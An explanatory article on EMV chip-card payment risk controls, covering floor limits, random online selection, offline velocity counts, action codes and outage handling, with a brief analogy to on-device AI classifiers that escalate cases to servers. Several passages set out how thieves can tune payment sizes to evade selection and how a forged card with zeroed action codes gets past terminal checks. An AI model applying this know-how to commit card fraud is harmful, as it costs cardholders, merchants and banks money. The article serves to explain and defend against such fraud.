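# Offline Floor Limits and Online Escalation in Chip-Card Payments, and What They Suggest for On-Device AI Classifiers

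## Who decides whether a card payment goes through?

Either the issuer or the payment terminal can approve a chip-card payment in a shop. The issuer is the bank that gave the customer the card and holds the account. The terminal, together with the chip in the card, can accept a payment without contacting anyone. EMV, the technical standard for chip-card payments, named after Europay, Mastercard and Visa, sets the rules for which of them decides. Under these rules, the terminal may approve small payments itself. It normally sends larger payments to the issuer, along with a random share of small ones and those on cards that have gone too long without contact with the issuer.

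EMV is close to universal. Hofmeier, Basin and colleagues (2025) put the number of EMV cards at 12.8 billion in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on contactless payments. But the division of labour is older than the chip. British shops were already accepting small card payments on their own authority when cards had magnetic stripes and the link to the bank was often a telephone.

### One payment, five parties

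When a shopper taps a card to pay £38 for groceries, the card exchanges data with the terminal by short-range radio. The terminal connects to the acquirer, the bank or firm that processes card payments for the merchant. A card network such as Visa or Mastercard links the acquirer to the card's issuer.

The terminal generates a random number and sends it to the card with the amount. The card returns its card number, expiry date, some certificates and, in the fullest version of the exchange, two cryptographic values.

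One of these is a digital signature. The card produces it with a private key, and the terminal checks it with the matching public key. The issuer has certified that public key, and a root authority has certified the issuer. The terminal keeps the root authority's key in memory, so it can check the signature without a connection. The standard's term for this is offline data authentication. A valid signature is good evidence that the card is a genuine card from a real bank.

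The other check is the cryptogram, a code that the card computes from the payment details, a secret key it shares with its issuer, and a counter that goes up with every payment. The terminal does not have the key, so it can forward the cryptogram but cannot check it. In Mastercard's version of the protocol, the signature also covers the cryptogram, so the terminal can notice if somebody has swapped the code on its way from the card, but only the issuer can check whether the original code was right. According to Hofmeier and colleagues, Visa's contactless version usually relies on either the signature or the issuer's answer, and rarely on both.

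If a thief took the card this morning, the chip is still genuine, its signature and cryptogram are still valid, and a terminal that examines only the card will find nothing wrong. The issuer learns about the theft because card owners call their bank. In *The Prevention of Cheque and Credit Card Fraud*, a study for the British Home Office, Levi, Bissell and Richardson (1991) looked at about 200 lost and stolen Barclaycards. They found that 98% of the owners had reported the loss to the bank themselves, and over 80% had done so within an hour of noticing it. The issuer also knows the customer's balance or credit limit and what the customer usually buys and where, and it runs its own fraud detection.

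Even the issuer may not know that a card is missing. About 12% of the Barclaycard owners took two or three days to notice that the card had gone, and until an owner notices, neither the card nor the bank's records show anything wrong. Levi and colleagues point out that sending every payment to the bank gives no protection in that interval. Fraud detection has improved a great deal since 1991, but until the owner reports the loss, it has to work from patterns.

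The shop has some information that the bank normally lacks. Staff can see who is paying and what is in the basket, and a trolley containing only spirits and razor blades might make a cashier hesitate even if the total alone would not concern a bank. The acquirer sees all the card payments that a shop puts through, which helps it spot a dishonest shop but reveals little about any one customer's account. But the issuer knows far more than anyone else about what matters most for a £38 payment, which is whether the money is there, whether the payment is normal for the customer, and whether anybody has reported the card stolen.

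### Floor limits and escalation

After checking the card, the terminal can decline the payment, accept it on the spot or send it to the card's issuer. In an offline approval, the terminal and card accept the payment without contacting the issuer. The terminal proposes to accept, but the chip can still reject the proposal based on limits the issuer has set. In an online authorization, the issuer decides while the customer waits. "Escalation" is a useful general term for passing a decision in this way from a local device to a better-informed central one.

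The floor limit is the main rule for when to escalate. EMVCo's *EMV Integrated Circuit Card Specifications for Payment Systems* (2022), the current text of the standard, requires the terminal to flag any payment equal to or greater than the limit. With a floor limit of £25, the £38 basket goes to the issuer, as would a basket of exactly £25. A £12 basket can be decided in the shop, although the terminal's other tests may still send it to the issuer. With a floor limit of zero, every payment goes to the issuer.

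EMVCo gives two reasons for these tests. High-value payments should have the issuer's positive consent, and chip-card payments in general should go online now and then because of "threats that might be undetectable in an offline environment". EMVCo did not expect the terminal to catch every threat, even among payments that looked fine, so it built in a way for the issuer to check some of them.

### The contactless limit, and what happens in an outage

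When newspapers write about a limit on card payments, they usually mean the contactless limit, which is separate from the floor limit. FStech's *FCA contactless limit removal takes effect* reported that until March 2026 a British shopper could tap a card for up to £100 without a PIN, but had to enter one after £300 of spending or five taps. The regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, now lets banks with strong fraud controls set their own limit, though most of the providers that replied to White for *Banks and payment firms can now scrap the £100 contactless limit* (2026) did not plan to go above £100 at launch.

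This contactless limit determines whether the shopper has to prove who they are, with a PIN or some other check, while the floor limit determines whether the bank has to approve the payment. Terminals hold them as separate settings, and Visa's *VSDC Contact & Contactless U.S. Acquirer Implementation Guide* (2020) lists them one after the other. A payment can therefore need one check without the other. A £12 tap in a shop with a floor limit of zero needs no PIN but still goes to the bank. A £60 payment with the card in the slot, at a terminal with a floor limit of £75, may need a PIN, which the chip itself can check, and the bank may not learn of the payment until the shop sends in its takings.

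Outages also cause confusion. Suppose the terminal tries to reach the issuer about the £38 basket and the line is dead. *Merchant Processing During Communications Disruptions*, a 2016 guide for American merchants from the EMV Migration Forum, an industry body, describes the options. If the amount is under the floor limit and within the card's own limits, the terminal and chip can still agree on an ordinary offline approval. Otherwise, they record a refusal. The shop may then let the customer take the groceries anyway, keep the payment details, and send the request once the line is back.

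That last option is deferred authorization. The issuer still decides, but only after the customer has taken the goods, and *Merchant Processing During Communications Disruptions* warns that the shop may have to bear the loss if the issuer declines. Visa's *Deferred Authorization Indicator Reminder* (2021) gives most merchants 24 hours to request authorization, and gives railways, bus lines and commuter services four days. The Federal Reserve (2024) observes that such a payment seems as quick to the payer as an online one, while the payee waits and carries the risk. A shop can also put a payment through to settlement without any decision from the issuer, which the industry calls a force post.

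When the bank's own system fails, the card network may answer in its place. Mastercard's *Transaction Processing Rules* (2025) provide for such a stand-in service, including the checking of chip cryptograms. This is an exception to the rule that only the issuer can check a cryptogram, but it does not allow the terminal to check one.

### Why shops were ever allowed to decide alone

Although the issuer is much better informed than the shop, shops in Britain around 1990 could approve payments without contacting the issuer, mostly to save on telephone charges.

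Acquirers at that time negotiated a floor limit with each shop. For payments above the limit, staff had to get authorization by telephone or electronic link, and a shop that skipped this step bore any loss itself. Payments below the limit needed no authorization. Levi and colleagues put the cost of an authorization call at about £1, and 95% of calls ended in approval. British shops sought authorization for only 17% of card transactions, against about 80% in the United States.

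Authorizing the other 83% of transactions would have cost roughly £580 million in 1990. Britain had about 700 million credit and charge card transactions that year, so it would have taken some 580 million more calls at £1 each. The major retail banks lost £68 million to Visa and MasterCard fraud in the same year. The estimate is crude, since it applies one price to every call and electronic links were already starting to bring that price down. But even if the calls had stopped all of the fraud, the estimate would have to be about eight times too high for universal checking to have paid for itself.

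Validating a card by telephone was also slow. When one of the Home Office researchers had a retailer check the researcher's own card this way, it took nine minutes and two calls, because a receptionist cut off the first one. Other trials with the same card averaged five minutes. Few supermarkets could hold up a queue for that long, and Levi and colleagues found managers pressing cashiers to get customers through the tills faster.

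For payments below the floor limit, the shop had little to go on. Some shops kept a hot card file, a list of lost or stolen cards. At one store card company's tills, this was a typed sheet stuck on with tape. Electronic versions for cheque guarantee cards held between 1,000 and 8,000 numbers, and even the largest could not hold a single week's losses. Otherwise, the cashier had only the signature to check. Over six months, the researchers deliberately signed differently from the signatures on their own cards, and in numerous transactions the cashier glanced at the signature briefly or not at all. An authorization call had the advantage of not relying on the cashier's judgment.

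Merchants could also bargain over floor limits. After a report by the Monopolies and Mergers Commission in 1988, acquirers competed harder for shops, and a merchant who disliked a low limit could threaten to sign up with a rival and get a higher one. Acquirers were also trying to save on authorization traffic. Floor limits in those years therefore reflected competition as well as estimates of fraud, and Levi and colleagues thought this helped dishonest merchants.

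Cheap data links have since removed much of the original reason for approving payments offline, but other reasons remain. Connections still fail, and some places have poor ones. Hofmeier and colleagues also note that the industry can make more money by accepting some bad payments, because customers whose good payments fail may take their business elsewhere.

### The likeness to on-device AI

Designers of on-device classifiers have a similar division to make. An on-device classifier is an AI model on a phone or computer that labels content or behaviour, for example by marking an incoming message as a likely scam. It can decide a case itself or escalate it to a larger model on a server. Like the terminal, it is in other people's hands, so an attacker can obtain a copy and test it to learn its limits. The server, like the issuer, is slower and more expensive to consult but has more information.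 Card fraudsters were exploiting such limits before there were chips to study. In London in 1990, they offered shop staff a share of the proceeds in return for, among other things, the store's floor limit.

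## How does a terminal choose which payments to send to the bank?

A thief who knows a shop's floor limit can keep every purchase under it, so a terminal that checked only the amount would approve repeated small payments on a stolen card. EMVCo's *EMV Integrated Circuit Card Specifications for Payment Systems Book 3* (2022) sets out three tests, together called terminal risk management. The terminal compares the amount with the floor limit, selects some of the smaller payments at random, and counts how many payments the card has made since its last contact with the issuer.

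The terminal runs the tests after it reads the card's data and before it asks the card for a cryptogram. A test that finds something sets a flag in the terminal verification results, a yes-or-no list of what the terminal's checks found. The tests do not approve or refuse payments themselves; settings from the issuer and the acquirer, called action codes, determine what each flag leads to. Under the settings in Visa's *Transaction Acceptance Device Guide* (2020), a terminal with a connection sends the payment to the issuer if any of the three tests sets a flag.

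Each chip also carries a setting for whether the terminal should run these tests, but EMVCo requires the terminal to run them regardless. That seems sensible, since a forger could otherwise make a card that turns them off.

### The floor limit and split sales

The terminal sets a flag called "Transaction exceeds floor limit" when a payment is above the floor limit or, despite the flag's name, exactly equal to it. If the limit is zero, the terminal sets the flag for every payment. Visa uses this to force payments online at American terminals that are not allowed to approve any themselves.

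The acquirer looks up the limit in the card network's rules, which vary by country and type of shop. Visa advises manufacturers to make terminals that can hold four limits, because a country may have different limits for domestic and foreign cards, and for chip and magnetic-stripe payments.

Suppose the limit is £50 and somebody with a stolen card wants an £80 coat. The thief could ask the cashier to put it through as two payments of £40, known as a split sale. To catch this, the terminal may keep a log of the payments it has approved, with at least the card number and amount of each. When the same card is used again, the terminal adds the amount of its most recent entry to the new payment. Here the sum is £80, which is over the limit, so the terminal sends the second payment to the issuer, although the first has already gone through.

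The log leaves gaps because the terminal adds only the most recent entry to the current payment. Four payments of £20 would all pass, since the terminal never adds up more than two of them and £40 is under the limit. For someone making repeated equal payments at one till, the log in effect halves the floor limit to £25, but it does not limit how many payments below that amount the card can make.

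The log is also optional. EMVCo leaves its length to others and says a small number of entries may be enough. At a busy till, a short log soon loses the relevant entry. Each log also covers only one terminal, so if a thief goes to another shop, the earlier payments won't appear in the log there.

None of this matters much for the log's purpose, which is to catch a single purchase that someone has split in two at one till within a few minutes. But a thief who buys £20 of goods in each of ten shops gets past both the floor limit and the log.

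### Random selection

Random transaction selection gives the issuer a chance to see some of those £20 payments. Visa requires this feature on every terminal that can approve payments offline.

The card network sets three numbers in addition to the floor limit. The target percentage is the share of small payments that the terminal should send online. The threshold is the amount at which this share starts to rise. The maximum percentage is the level the share approaches just below the floor limit. EMVCo calls the rising part "biased" selection because it favours larger payments.

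For a payment between the threshold and the floor limit, the terminal works out a percentage by linear interpolation:

interpolation factor = (amount − threshold) ÷ (floor limit − threshold)

percentage for this payment = target percentage + interpolation factor × (maximum percentage − target percentage)

Suppose a terminal has a floor limit of £50, a threshold of £20, a target of 10% and a maximum of 40%. A £35 payment is halfway between the threshold and the limit, so the interpolation factor is 15 ÷ 30, or 0.5. The percentage is then 10 + 0.5 × 30, which is 25%. With these settings, the percentage rises by one point for every extra pound, from 10% at £20 to 39% at £49. It stays at 10% for payments below £20.

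The terminal then draws a random number from 1 to 99 and selects the payment if the number is no higher than the percentage. For the £35 payment, 25 of the 99 possible numbers lead to selection, so the chance is 25/99, or about 25.3%. A network can set the percentage anywhere from 0 to 99, and because the draw stops at 99, a setting of 99 selects every payment.

The random number has to be hard to predict, or a thief could work out when to use the card without the payment being sent to the bank. EMVCo's *EMV 4.3 Book 4* (2011), an earlier edition of the volume on terminals, allows the terminal to use a hardware generator or to compute the number from inputs such as earlier cryptograms, the date and time, and the terminal's count of payments, preferably with an encryption key. Without a key, a thief who knew the inputs and the method could compute the same number.

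### What a thief can expect to spend

If a thief makes payments of the same size, one after another, and the issuer refuses the first one it receives, the thief gets an average of (1 − p) ÷ p payments through before the terminal selects one, where p is the chance of selection. This calculation ignores the log and the count of consecutive payments. For £20 payments, p is 10/99, so the average is 8.9 payments, worth £178.

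| Size of each payment | Chance of selection | Average number of payments before the first selection | Average spending before the first selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| £10 | 10/99 | 8.9 | £89 |
| £20 | 10/99 | 8.9 | £178 |
| £35 | 25/99 | 3.0 | £104 |
| £49 | 39/99 | 1.5 | £75 |

In this example, a thief gets the most on average by spending £20 at a time, which is the threshold, or a little more if the terminal rounds percentages down. Up to £20, a bigger payment carries no extra risk. Above that, the chance of selection rises faster than the value of each payment, so a thief who spends £49 at a time, just under the floor limit, gets less on average than one who spends £10 at a time.

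If the terminal gave every payment under £50 the same 10% chance of being sent to the bank, a thief spending £49 at a time could expect to get away with about £436. The bias cuts that to £75 without sending any more of the payments below £20 to the bank.

But whether the threshold is the thief's best amount depends on the settings. If the maximum were 20% instead of 40%, payments of £49 would bring in about £200 on average, compared with £178 at the threshold, so the obvious tactic of staying just under the limit would be the better one. A network that sets these numbers has to check the thief's best choice across the whole range, because a high percentage near the limit does not help if the thief can take more with smaller payments.

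Lowering the threshold to £10 would leave the thief little to gain from knowing the settings. With the other settings unchanged, the thief could expect between £75 and £100 for any payment size from £10 to £49. The change would also slow down more honest customers' payments. The chance that a £20 payment goes online would rise from about 10% to about 17%, and each online payment takes longer at the till and uses the link to the bank.

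The network could also double the target percentage to 20%. A thief spending £20 at a time would then expect to steal £79 instead of £178, but the terminal would also send about twice as many honest small payments to the bank. Nearly all of the extra checks would be on honest payments, because nearly all small payments are honest.

Individual losses vary widely around these averages. With the original settings and payments of £20 each, about one thief in ten would have the first payment selected. About a third would make at least ten payments, worth £200 or more, before the first selection, and roughly one in eight would make at least twenty. Random selection keeps the average loss down but does not limit the loss from any one card.

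### Counting payments since the last online one

Velocity checking provides that ceiling. The chip stores the current value of its payment counter and the value at the last online payment. The terminal reads both, subtracts the earlier value from the current one, and compares the difference with two limits that the issuer has put on the card, the lower and upper consecutive offline limits.

If the lower limit is five and the counter stood at 212 when the card last went online, the counter is 213 at the next payment and the difference is 1. At the fifth payment the difference is 5. EMVCo specifies that a difference equal to the limit does not exceed it, unlike the rule for the floor limit, so this payment can still stay offline. At the sixth payment the difference is 6, and the terminal sets a flag.

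With a floor limit of £50, each of the five offline payments must be under £50, so a thief could spend less than £250 offline before the terminal tries to contact the issuer. If the owner had made two offline payments before losing the card, the thief could make only three.

This count is stored in the card, so it covers payments at every shop, whereas the split-sale log is stored in the terminal and covers only one till. A thief who visits ten shops still gets only five offline payments in total, as long as the terminals can connect.

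The count and the random draw work well together. With the same invented settings, and assuming that the issuer refuses the first payment it sees, a thief with five offline payments available could expect to spend about £73 at £20 a time, £80 at £30 a time and £69 at £49 a time. The best amount is now higher, at around £30, but the choice of amount makes little difference. The £20 tactic depended on occasional long runs of small payments, and the count stops every run at five. With the count but no random draw, the thief could spend £49 at a time and be sure of spending £245 in total.

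#### When the line is down

The upper limit is for terminals that cannot go online. According to EMVCo, the issuer asks to be contacted once the card passes the lower limit, but a terminal without a connection may keep completing payments offline until the card reaches the upper one. After that, the issuer might prefer the terminal to reject any payment it cannot send. The count resets to zero after an online payment in which the card verifies that the reply came from its issuer.

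If the upper limit is eight, a thief who sought out terminals with no connection could make eight payments of just under £50, almost £400 in total. Random selection would be little help, because a terminal with no connection can't send the selected payments to the issuer. The issuer has to decide how much of this risk to accept so that honest customers can still pay on a train or during an outage.

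Issuers can also limit the total amount spent offline. The Secure Technology Alliance's *Payments Roadmap in the US*, a guide from an American industry body, describes both kinds of limit, which the chip applies. In its example, the lower limits are three consecutive offline payments and $50 in total, and the upper limits are five payments and $100. When purchases are large, the card reaches the limit on the total first. For example, two payments of $30 would exceed the lower limit of $50 but not the lower limit of three payments.

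If an issuer sets the lower limits to zero and the upper limits above zero, the card is what the Secure Technology Alliance calls "online preferring." The terminal sends each payment to the issuer for a decision whenever it has a connection, and otherwise the card can use a small offline allowance. If the issuer sets all the limits to zero, the card can't be used for offline payments.

#### When the numbers are missing

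The terminal's count relies on data from the card, and EMVCo has rules for when that data is missing or makes no sense. If the card has both limits but does not return one of the counter values, the terminal sets the flags for both limits, as if the card had exceeded both. It does the same if the current counter is no higher than the value from the last online payment, which should never happen on a working card. If the value from the last online payment is zero, the card has never been online, and the terminal sets a "New card" flag.

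If the card lacks either of the two limits, however, the terminal skips the whole check. This makes sense for genuine cards, since some issuers may not want the terminal to count, and the chip can still apply its own limits. But it also means that anyone who can make a card can easily avoid the check by leaving out a limit.

### When the bank has no reason to refuse

The calculations so far assume that the issuer refuses the first payment it receives from the thief. For a stolen card, that depends mostly on whether the owner has noticed and reported the loss. The Barclaycard study showed that this can take days, and in the meantime the issuer could well approve an ordinary-looking £20 payment.

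If the issuer approves the payment at that point, the card has been online successfully, so its count resets to zero and the thief can make five more offline payments. The £250 limit therefore applies to each period between contacts with the issuer, and the total loss can be several times higher if the theft goes unreported.

This matters for the random draw as well. If the issuer refuses only half of the payments that the terminal selects at random, and we again ignore the count, a thief spending £20 at a time could expect to spend about £376 before the first refusal, including the payments the issuer approved. That is more than double the £178 in the table. Real issuers should do better on repeated payments, because each one they see gives their fraud detection more information. But even perfect selection by the terminal protects nobody if the issuer knows no more than the shop.

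The calculations also cover only what happens up to the first refusal. A thief could then try for another offline approval at another shop, unless the issuer uses its reply to block the chip. The standard includes commands for this, and once the chip has carried one out, the thief can no longer use the card.

Visa says the purpose of random selection is to protect against "fraudulent cards designed to operate exclusively offline". The issuer can detect a forged card even if nobody reports it, because a forger without the card's secret key cannot produce a valid cryptogram. A single contact with the issuer should therefore be enough, so the assumption behind the £178 is much safer for forged cards than for stolen ones.

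The count is almost useless against a forged card because both its limits and its counter values come from the card. A forger who controls the card's answers can leave out a limit or report that the card has just made an online payment. The count does work against a thief with a stolen genuine card, who cannot reset the counter. Random selection uses the card's data only to identify which network's settings apply, so a forger cannot avoid it in the same way.

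The floor limit requires the fewest assumptions of the three tests, because the terminal already has the amount and can compare it with the limit without information from the issuer or the chip. Using it does assume that large payments deserve more of the bank's attention than small ones. This is reasonable for a single payment, but a thief's total also depends on the number of payments, which is why the other two tests exist.

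Shops can add information too. The standard still allows for a hot card file, now called an "exception file", in the terminal's memory. A terminal that has one must check it for the card and set a flag if the card is listed. EMVCo also allows a cashier who is suspicious of the customer to force a payment online, if the card network's rules permit it. The cashier who sees the trolley of spirits and razor blades can therefore act without refusing the sale, although the issuer receives only the flag and not the reason for the suspicion.

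### Which terminals are exempt

Banks and merchants must run the tests on the terminals they control, except where a test would serve no purpose. A terminal that always goes online, such as a cash machine or a shop terminal with a floor limit of zero, need not run any of the three. EMVCo recommends that the acquirer run any tests such a terminal skips, subject to the card network's rules.

A terminal that can never go online does not have to select payments at random, because it has nowhere to send them. It still has to compare amounts with the floor limit and check the count. EMVCo also exempts terminals controlled by the cardholder rather than by a bank or shop.

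Visa requires terminals that can approve payments offline to run the floor limit check and random selection. They run the count only if the issuer has put the necessary data on the card, so the same terminal may apply different checks to cards from different banks.

Contactless payments follow a shorter routine than payments with the card inserted, which go through the full sequence of three tests. Visa allows no more than half a second for the exchange between card and reader, so the reader may get the amount and run some of its checks before it prompts the customer to tap. The reader has a separate floor limit for contactless payments, and when the customer taps, it signals to the card whether it requires an online decision.

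The three tests are still part of the current standard, version 4.4. According to EMVCo (2026), laboratories that approve new terminals must now use a test plan for that version. EMVCo has begun to retire some old features of the contact chip, such as sending an unencrypted PIN to the card at unattended machines, but the three tests are not among them.

Many terminals do not need them, however. The United States has a floor limit of zero, and Visa tells acquirers there that their terminals do not need to support terminal risk management. Nets' *Visa Zero floor limit* (2023), a notice from a European payment processor, states that Visa has required a zero floor limit since 18 October 2019, though existing special agreements with Nets continue. A terminal with a zero limit sends every Visa payment to the issuer, so there are none left to select at random.

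## What happens when card, terminal and bank disagree?

The issuer and the acquirer choose their action codes separately, so they may disagree about how to respond to a flag. The chip can then overrule the terminal's decision, but only with a stricter one. It can refuse a payment even after the issuer has approved it.

### Flags and action codes

The current edition of the standard defines 37 of the 40 flags in the terminal verification results. Five concern the floor limit, the random draw and the count of offline payments. Others record that the card has expired, that a signature check failed or that the customer did not enter a PIN. A few record a success, such as a passed fingerprint check.

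An action code is a list of the same length, with a 1 or a 0 for each flag. A 1 means the terminal must act if it has set that flag. EMVCo defines three kinds of code. The denial code marks the flags that make the terminal refuse the payment without trying to contact the issuer. The online code marks the flags that make it send the payment to the issuer. The default code marks the flags that make it refuse the payment when it cannot reach the issuer. The card holds the issuer's version of each code and the terminal holds the acquirer's, so there are six codes in three pairs.

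The terminal compares its flags with the denial codes, then the online codes and, if necessary, the default codes. In each pair, a 1 from either bank is enough. If F is the list of flags, I is the issuer's code and A is the acquirer's code, the terminal acts when

F AND (I OR A)

has a 1 in at least one position. Neither bank can use a 0 to cancel the other's 1. If no flag matches the denial or online codes, the terminal proposes an offline approval.

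These invented settings cover four of the flags:

| Flag | Denial codes (issuer / acquirer) | Online codes (issuer / acquirer) | Default codes (issuer / acquirer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service not allowed for this card | 1 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Signature check failed | 0 / 0 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| Payment at or above the floor limit | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 |
| Upper offline limit exceeded | 0 / 0 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 0 |

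With these settings, the terminal refuses a service that the issuer has ruled out for the card, even though the acquirer allows it. It also sends payments above the floor limit to the issuer, even though the issuer did not ask for them.

The terminal may compare flags and codes more than once. For example, if the denial codes rule out expired cards, it can refuse one without asking for a PIN.

### The one-way rule

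The terminal puts its decision to the card by requesting a particular type of cryptogram. There are three types, and the card does not have to return the one that the terminal requested:

| The terminal requests | The card may return |
|---|---|
| Approval offline (a "transaction certificate", TC) | Approval, a request to go online, or refusal |
| Online authorization (an "authorisation request cryptogram", ARQC) | A request to go online, or refusal |
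| Refusal (an "application authentication cryptogram", AAC) | Refusal |

The card can turn the terminal's proposed approval into an escalation or a refusal, but it cannot turn an escalation into an offline approval. If a card responds more leniently than the terminal requested, EMVCo treats this as a card fault, and the terminal must end the transaction.

An offline approval therefore requires both the card and the terminal to allow it, which limits the damage when one of them is too lenient. If an acquirer misconfigures its terminals so that they request offline approval for almost everything, a card with sensible limits will still request online authorization once it reaches them. If the issuer's settings are too loose, a well-configured terminal can require online authorization, and the card can only go online or decline the transaction.

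Suppose the terminal and the card each miss 10% of the payments that should go to the issuer. If their mistakes are independent, only 1% get past both. But if each device also escalates 10% of harmless payments, together they needlessly escalate 19%.

The card's and terminal's errors are not always independent, though. The rule works well against bad settings, because two banks are unlikely to make the same mistake. It does much less against the use of a card reported stolen that morning, because normally neither the chip nor the terminal has a record of the report. Both will miss the payment unless one of the general tests happens to catch it.

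The 2022 edition of the standard added a signature method called XDA, in which the terminal checks a signature on the card's reply. If the check fails, the terminal can try to go online even though the card has approved the transaction, unless the denial codes call for refusal.

The rule applies to the devices, but a cashier can sometimes override it. According to EMVCo's *EMV Integrated Circuit Card Specifications for Payment Systems, Book 4* (2011), a staffed terminal may let the shop force a payment through after the card has refused it, if the card network's rules allow this. The terminal must then mark the payment as forced when reporting it.

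### A £60 payment with the line up

If a customer inserts a card to pay £60 at a terminal with a £50 floor limit and the settings in the table above, the terminal sets the floor limit flag. Neither denial code has a 1 for that flag, but the acquirer's online code does, so the terminal requests an online cryptogram.

The chip runs whatever checks the issuer has given it and returns the cryptogram. The terminal sends it to the issuer with the payment details. The issuer checks the cryptogram and decides whether to approve the payment.

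If the issuer approves, it can add its own cryptogram to the reply. The terminal passes this to the card, which can check that the reply came from its issuer. The terminal then sends the card a second request, this time for an approval, and the card either approves or refuses. The card cannot request to go online again, and it will not produce a third cryptogram for the same payment.

If the issuer declines a payment, the terminal requests a refusal and the card has to return one. The card can also refuse a payment that the issuer has approved. For instance, an issuer might set its cards to require a valid cryptogram in every reply from the issuer. If an older system between the shop and the issuer drops that cryptogram, the terminal receives an approval from the issuer and a refusal from the card.

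The refusal overrides the approval the issuer has already given for the £60, so the issuer's records are now wrong. If the acquirer records payments as they come in online, the terminal must send a reversal, a message that cancels the issuer's approval.

An issuer can also ask the shop to telephone instead of approving or declining the payment. EMVCo requires staffed terminals to support this, but staff can skip the call and accept or decline the payment themselves. The card still has to return its final cryptogram, so it can refuse a payment that the cashier has accepted.

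### The same payment with the line down

When the line is down, the process is the same until the terminal tries and fails to contact the issuer. The terminal then compares the same flags with the default codes.

In the invented settings, both default codes have a 0 for the floor limit flag. The terminal therefore requests an approval from the card and sends a response code meaning that it was unable to go online. The chip can apply stricter or looser limits than usual because of the outage. If it approves the payment, the customer has spent £60 without the issuer's consent, even though the terminal's floor limit is £50.

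Under the standard, then, the floor limit caps offline approvals during an outage only if at least one default code has a 1 for it or the chip refuses the payment. In the American guide to outages discussed earlier, shops record a refusal for a payment over the limit, which is what happens if either bank has put that 1 in its code.

If the issuer had put a 1 in its default code, the terminal would have requested a refusal, and the card would have had to return one. Suppose instead that the card's upper limit is eight offline payments and this is the ninth since it last contacted the issuer. The terminal then also sets the flag for the upper limit. The issuer's default code has a 1 for that flag, so the terminal refuses the £60 payment, even though its size alone would not have caused a refusal.

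An outage can therefore turn an escalation into an offline approval. The card cannot do this on its own, because the terminal has to make a new request and the default codes have to allow it. The one-way rule applies to each request, not to the payment as a whole. A bank with strict online codes and lenient default codes is well protected only while the connection works.

#### When the reply gets lost

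The terminal can end up without a usable answer because the line is dead, or because the reply arrives too late or in a form the terminal cannot read. After any retries that the acquirer or network requires, EMVCo has the terminal treat all of these cases as an outage.

Suppose the issuer refuses the £60 because the owner has reported the card stolen, but the refusal never reaches the shop. The terminal cannot distinguish a lost refusal from a lost approval. With the invented settings, it would request an offline approval from the card, and the thief could leave with the goods.

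Conversely, the issuer may have approved a payment that the terminal refuses because it never received the reply. Where the acquirer records payments online, the terminal sends a reversal after a lost reply, whatever its final decision, so that customers don't pay for goods they did not get. If the card approved the payment offline, the terminal also creates a separate payment record for the acquirer. These messages correct the accounts but can't recover stolen goods.

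#### Terminals that always go online

A terminal designed to send every payment to the issuer may still approve one offline if it fails to connect. After the failed attempt, EMVCo allows the terminal to skip the default codes and request a refusal. It also allows the terminal to consult the codes, which it notes may lead to a request for approval. An acquirer that wants no offline approvals therefore has to check whether its terminals always try to connect and what they do when the connection fails.

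A terminal that never has a connection can skip the online codes but must still check the denial and default codes. Its decisions therefore depend mostly on the default codes at all times, not just during outages.

How lenient the default codes should be depends on how much fraud banks will accept to keep shops open during an outage. That choice is now under review in Europe.

### Missing codes and codes full of zeros

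All six codes are optional, so the standard specifies what the terminal should assume when one is missing:

| Missing code | The issuer's code counts as | The acquirer's code counts as |
|---|---|---|
| Denial | All zeros | All zeros |
| Online | All ones | All zeros |
| Default | All ones | All zeros |

If a card has no issuer codes, any flag sends the payment online, or leads to refusal if the terminal cannot connect. Some flags record good results, such as a passed fingerprint check. Read literally, the rule sends even those payments to the issuer, or refuses them during an outage. A payment with no flags can still go through offline.

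If the acquirer's codes are missing, by contrast, the terminal relies on the codes on the card alone. This is reasonable if the card is genuine, since its issuer presumably chose the codes with some care, but dangerous if the card is forged.

A forger would do better to fill all three issuer codes with zeros than to leave them out, because the terminal assumes ones for the online and default codes if they are missing. EMVCo warns that, without protection in the terminal, a card with zeros in all three codes would have "no possibility of going online or declining transactions".

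Suppose somebody uses this card to buy a £500 television at a terminal with a £50 floor limit and no acquirer codes. The terminal sets the floor limit flag and, because the forger has no valid signature, the flag for a failed signature check. It may set several others, but none of the flags has any effect because every code is all zeros. The terminal requests an offline approval, and the forged card returns one. The cryptogram in it is a meaningless number, but the terminal cannot check it.

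The one-way rule does not help here, because the terminal requested an approval and the card gave one, which the rule allows. Agreement between the two devices offers no protection when a criminal has programmed one of them and the other follows its instructions.

EMVCo's remedy is for the acquirer to set the signature-related flags to 1 in the terminal's online and default codes. These flags cover signature checks that failed or were not performed, and cases where the terminal lacks a key it needs or cannot recover one from the card. The forged card then triggers one of these flags, and the terminal sends the payment to the issuer, which can detect the wrong cryptogram, or refuses the payment if the line is down.

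These settings do not include the denial code, so if a card fails the signature check, the terminal still sends the transaction to the issuer for a decision when there is a connection. This seems right, since a genuine card may fail because the terminal lacks a key. However, EMVCo "strongly" recommends the settings but does not require them.

A thief might instead try to rewrite the action codes on a genuine card. The signature check covers the records the issuer has marked for it. If the codes are among those records, changing them makes the check fail.

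The recommended settings are also a minimum. They don't protect against a stolen card, which is genuine and so passes the signature check. If the issuer's online code has a 0 for the floor limit and the acquirer has set only the minimum, the terminal could propose to approve the £500 television offline even though the floor limit flag is set, and only the chip could then stop the payment. The acquirer needs a 1 for the floor limit in its own online code to make the limit effective whatever the issuer has chosen.

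### The card's own checks

The standard leaves most of the chip's own checks, known as card risk management, to the issuer. The terminal receives no indication of whether the chip has run any. But an optional part of the standard, the Common Core Definitions, sets a minimum for these checks.

A card that follows these definitions tracks the number and total value of its offline payments against the lower and upper limits described earlier. Once the card passes a lower limit, it turns every proposed approval into a request to go online, if the terminal can connect. Once it passes an upper limit, it declines any payment that the terminal cannot send to the issuer. Issuers may make an exception for unattended, shop-controlled machines that never have a connection, which can include vending machines and ticket dispensers.

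If a customer pulls the card out before the issuer's reply arrives, the card records that its last online payment was incomplete. At the next terminal with a connection, the card must request to go online. A thief who removes the card to avoid a refusal therefore only delays it, unless the next terminal has no connection. Issuers can choose whether the card refuses the payment in that case.

Issuers can also set the card to request to go online after too many wrong PINs or after a reply it could not verify. The chip stores a record of these events, so the record is kept from one shop to the next. When the card goes online, it sends the issuer a summary of the events with the cryptogram.

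### Resetting the count

The card has to verify the issuer's reply before it restarts the offline count, because otherwise a thief with a tampered terminal could send the card a false reply and get a new offline allowance whenever the old one ran out. The Common Core Definitions let issuers reset the card's own counters without verification, but an issuer that does so gives up this protection.

On cards that follow these definitions, the issuer's reply can set the counters to zero, leave them as they are, add the current payment to them, or set them to their upper limits.

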